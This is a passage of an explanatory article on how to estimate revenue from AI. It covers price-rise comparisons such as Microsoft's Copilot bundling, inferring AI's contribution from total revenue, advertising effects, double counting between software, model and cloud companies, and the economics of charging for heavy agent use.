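Companies can also compare sales before and after a price rise. In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its American Microsoft 365 Personal plan and raised the price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. If a million people kept the plan, Microsoft would earn an extra $3 million a month, but some of them would have paid more without any AI, and some may have thought they had no choice. Microsoft still offered existing subscribers a cheaper plan without Copilot, but in October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued it, alleging that it had hidden this option from about 2.7 million customers. Showing the two plans side by side would be a better test, because anyone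 who picked the more expensive one would have chosen to pay $3 more for the extra features.

AI revenue is even harder to isolate in business packages. Microsoft's 2026 price increase for E3 also paid for new security and device-management tools, so the extra $3 can't all be AI revenue.

Outsiders often have only the growth in a company's total revenue to estimate how much AI adds. Google's search revenue rose from $54 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $63 billion a year later. If AI caused all of that growth, it would have added $9 billion. Growth had been about 12.5% the year before, and if AI caused only the acceleration since then, it would have added about $2 billion. Neither estimate allows for changes in the economy or in the number of ads that Google shows.

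Companies' own figures, such as Meta's 3.5% increase in clicks, usually come from experiments that outsiders can't run, so they are more useful than guesses based on total revenue. But a company that has spent billions on chips wants to show investors a return, and it can choose which results to publish. Clicks also don't translate directly into income, because advertisers will bid less for the extra clicks if each one leads to fewer sales.

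Advertisers have the same difficulty judging what ChatGPT's ads do for them. Days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). A shop may credit an ad for a sale to someone who had already decided to buy its shoes, or miss that someone who bought them through Google had seen the ad in ChatGPT. The growing number of advertisers shows interest but not that the ads work. Better evidence will come in 2027, when companies that tested the ads decide whether to keep paying.

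### Missing and double-counted revenue

The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that sell AI directly leaves out Meta's gains from better ad ranking, the AI part of an office package's price, and Google's income from any extra searches. This income can be large, but outsiders cannot separate it from the rest of those companies' revenue.

Adding the revenue of software and cloud companies creates the opposite problem, because several companies count the same money. Suppose a shop pays a software company 99 cents to resolve a support query, and the software company spends 30 cents of it on Claude through Amazon. Amazon keeps 4.8 cents as a 16% fee, and Anthropic pays Amazon another 4.5 cents, or 15% of its revenue, for computing. The table assumes that Amazon records both payments as revenue.

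| Company | Revenue it records | Paid to others in the chain | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 99.0 cents | 30.0 cents | 69.0 cents |
| Anthropic | 30.0 cents | 9.3 cents | 20.7 cents |
| Amazon | 9.3 cents | none | 9.3 cents |
| Total | 138.3 cents | 39.3 cents | 99.0 cents |

Together, the companies record 138.3 cents of revenue, but the customer spent only 99 cents. Including the chips that Amazon bought would make the total higher still. To avoid counting the same money more than once, an analyst can count only what the final customer pays, or add up what each company keeps after paying the others.

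Cursor and GitHub Copilot brought in $1.2 billion for Anthropic in 2025. Their own subscribers' payments funded at least part of that, so adding their revenue to Anthropic's risks counting the same money twice. Investment also distorts revenue figures. If Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's revenue rises before any outside customer has paid for AI.

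### When to charge indirectly

Indirect income works best with light users, because an advertiser or employer can cover their small cost without the users having to decide anything.

Building AI into an existing product also suits improvements that nobody would buy separately. Meta could not sell better ad ranking to the people who see the ads, and an email program would annoy its users by charging a tenth of a cent for each suggested phrase. This approach favors companies that already have large audiences. Google can put Gemini in front of people who are already searching or writing email, while a new company would have to pay to reach them.

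Heavy agent use costs too much for either method to cover. The 50-step coding task costs about $2 at Opus 5.5's list prices and perhaps 50 cents to serve, which is more than three months of ad income from the average free ChatGPT user. A higher package price doesn't cover much more. If an office package rises by $3 a month and a light user costs 50 cents to serve, $2.50 is left over. A programmer who uses $1,260 of tokens a month at list prices would cost about $315 to serve, so it would take about 125 light users to cover the loss. If more than one employee in 126 used agents that much, the higher price would not cover the cost of the AI.

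A company that sells such a package can limit the included use and charge for the rest, as Microsoft does with its agent products. Charging for results can also work for agents, provided that the job is small and both sides can tell when it is finished, as is usually true of a support query. Rebuilding a company's accounting software is a large job with no clear end, and a provider that accepted a fixed fee for it would have to pay for any extra months of work.
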